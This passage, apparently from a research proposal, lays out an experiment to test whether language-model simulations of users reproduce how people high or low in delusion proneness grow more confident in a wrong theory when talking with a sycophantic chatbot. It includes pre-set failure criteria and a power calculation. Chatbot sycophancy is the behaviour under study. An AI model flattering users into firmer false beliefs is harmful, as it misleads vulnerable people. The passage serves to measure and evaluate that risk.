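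1. **Measure the traits.** Researchers recruit 1,600 adults, half from the top quarter of PDI scores and half from the bottom quarter. Before anyone talks to a chatbot, participants also take tests of general ability and read stories like Jenny's.
2. **Record changes in belief.** Participants study storm records from a fictional island and propose a theory of what causes the storms. The records are random, so every theory is wrong. Participants rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and discuss the theory for ten turns with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, assigned at random. They rate their confidence again, then see new records that contradict the theory and give a final rating. The researchers explain everything afterward.
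3. **Build the simulated users.** The researchers split the participants at random into two halves of 800. They use everything from one half to write the instructions for the simulated users, or to train a model, and then make no further changes.
4. **Test them on the other half.** Each of the remaining 800 people gets a simulated copy. The model sees the person's answers to each trait question, their theory and their starting confidence, but nothing from their conversation. The copy then talks to the same chatbot as the person did.

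Item-by-item answers and real starting beliefs are worth including because simulations did badly without them in *The Average Patient* and in work by Pohl and colleagues. The storm task also has to be new, so that the model can't have learned people's answers to it in training. Weatherhead and colleagues included newly written tests for the same reason.

The main result is the interaction, which is how much more the sycophantic chatbot raises confidence in high scorers than in low scorers. If sycophancy has an average effect of half a standard deviation and the trait matters as much as in the experiment proposed earlier, the interaction between these two extreme groups would be about 0.40 standard deviations. With 800 people in the test half, its standard error is 4/√800, or 0.14, so the plausible range for real people would be about 0.12 to 0.68. A language model's estimate could easily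 fall within a range that wide, and halving the width would take four times as many people.

The researchers should decide what counts as failure before they see the results. These are possible rules:

| What they check | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| The trait | Copies of high and low scorers differ on the PDI but not on the reasoning tests, although the real people differ on both |
| The interaction | The copies' result falls outside the range for real people |
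| Invented effects | The copies show a clear trait difference that the real people don't |
| Variety | The copies' changes in confidence vary less than half as much as people's |
| Escalation | The copies become more confident with the neutral chatbot, although people don't |
| Choice of model | The copies pass when one model plays them and fail when another does |
| Simple prediction | An equation based on PDI scores and starting confidence predicts people's changes better than their copies do |

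The last rule may be the hardest to satisfy. The researchers would fit the equation to the first half of the participants and apply it to the second half, which takes very little work. A simulated user that predicts less accurately than the equation might still be useful for finding bad replies, since an equation can't hold a conversation, but it shouldn't be treated as evidence about who is susceptible.

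If the real high and low scorers respond alike, the procedure could detect a false trait difference in the simulated users, but it couldn't show that they would reproduce a real one accurately.

Researchers could then test the simulated users that pass with a chatbot that is new to both them and the volunteers. They would use the simulated users to predict how much the chatbot strengthens people's wrong theories, then check the prediction with new volunteers. Success would support using simulated users to compare chatbots' effects on harmless beliefs. Using them to represent someone who has stopped sleeping and thinks the news is about him would be much harder to justify, because no experiment could ethically collect the matching human data. Checking predictions about delusions would require counting how many people become ill while using each chatbot and how many use it heavily and stay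 well.
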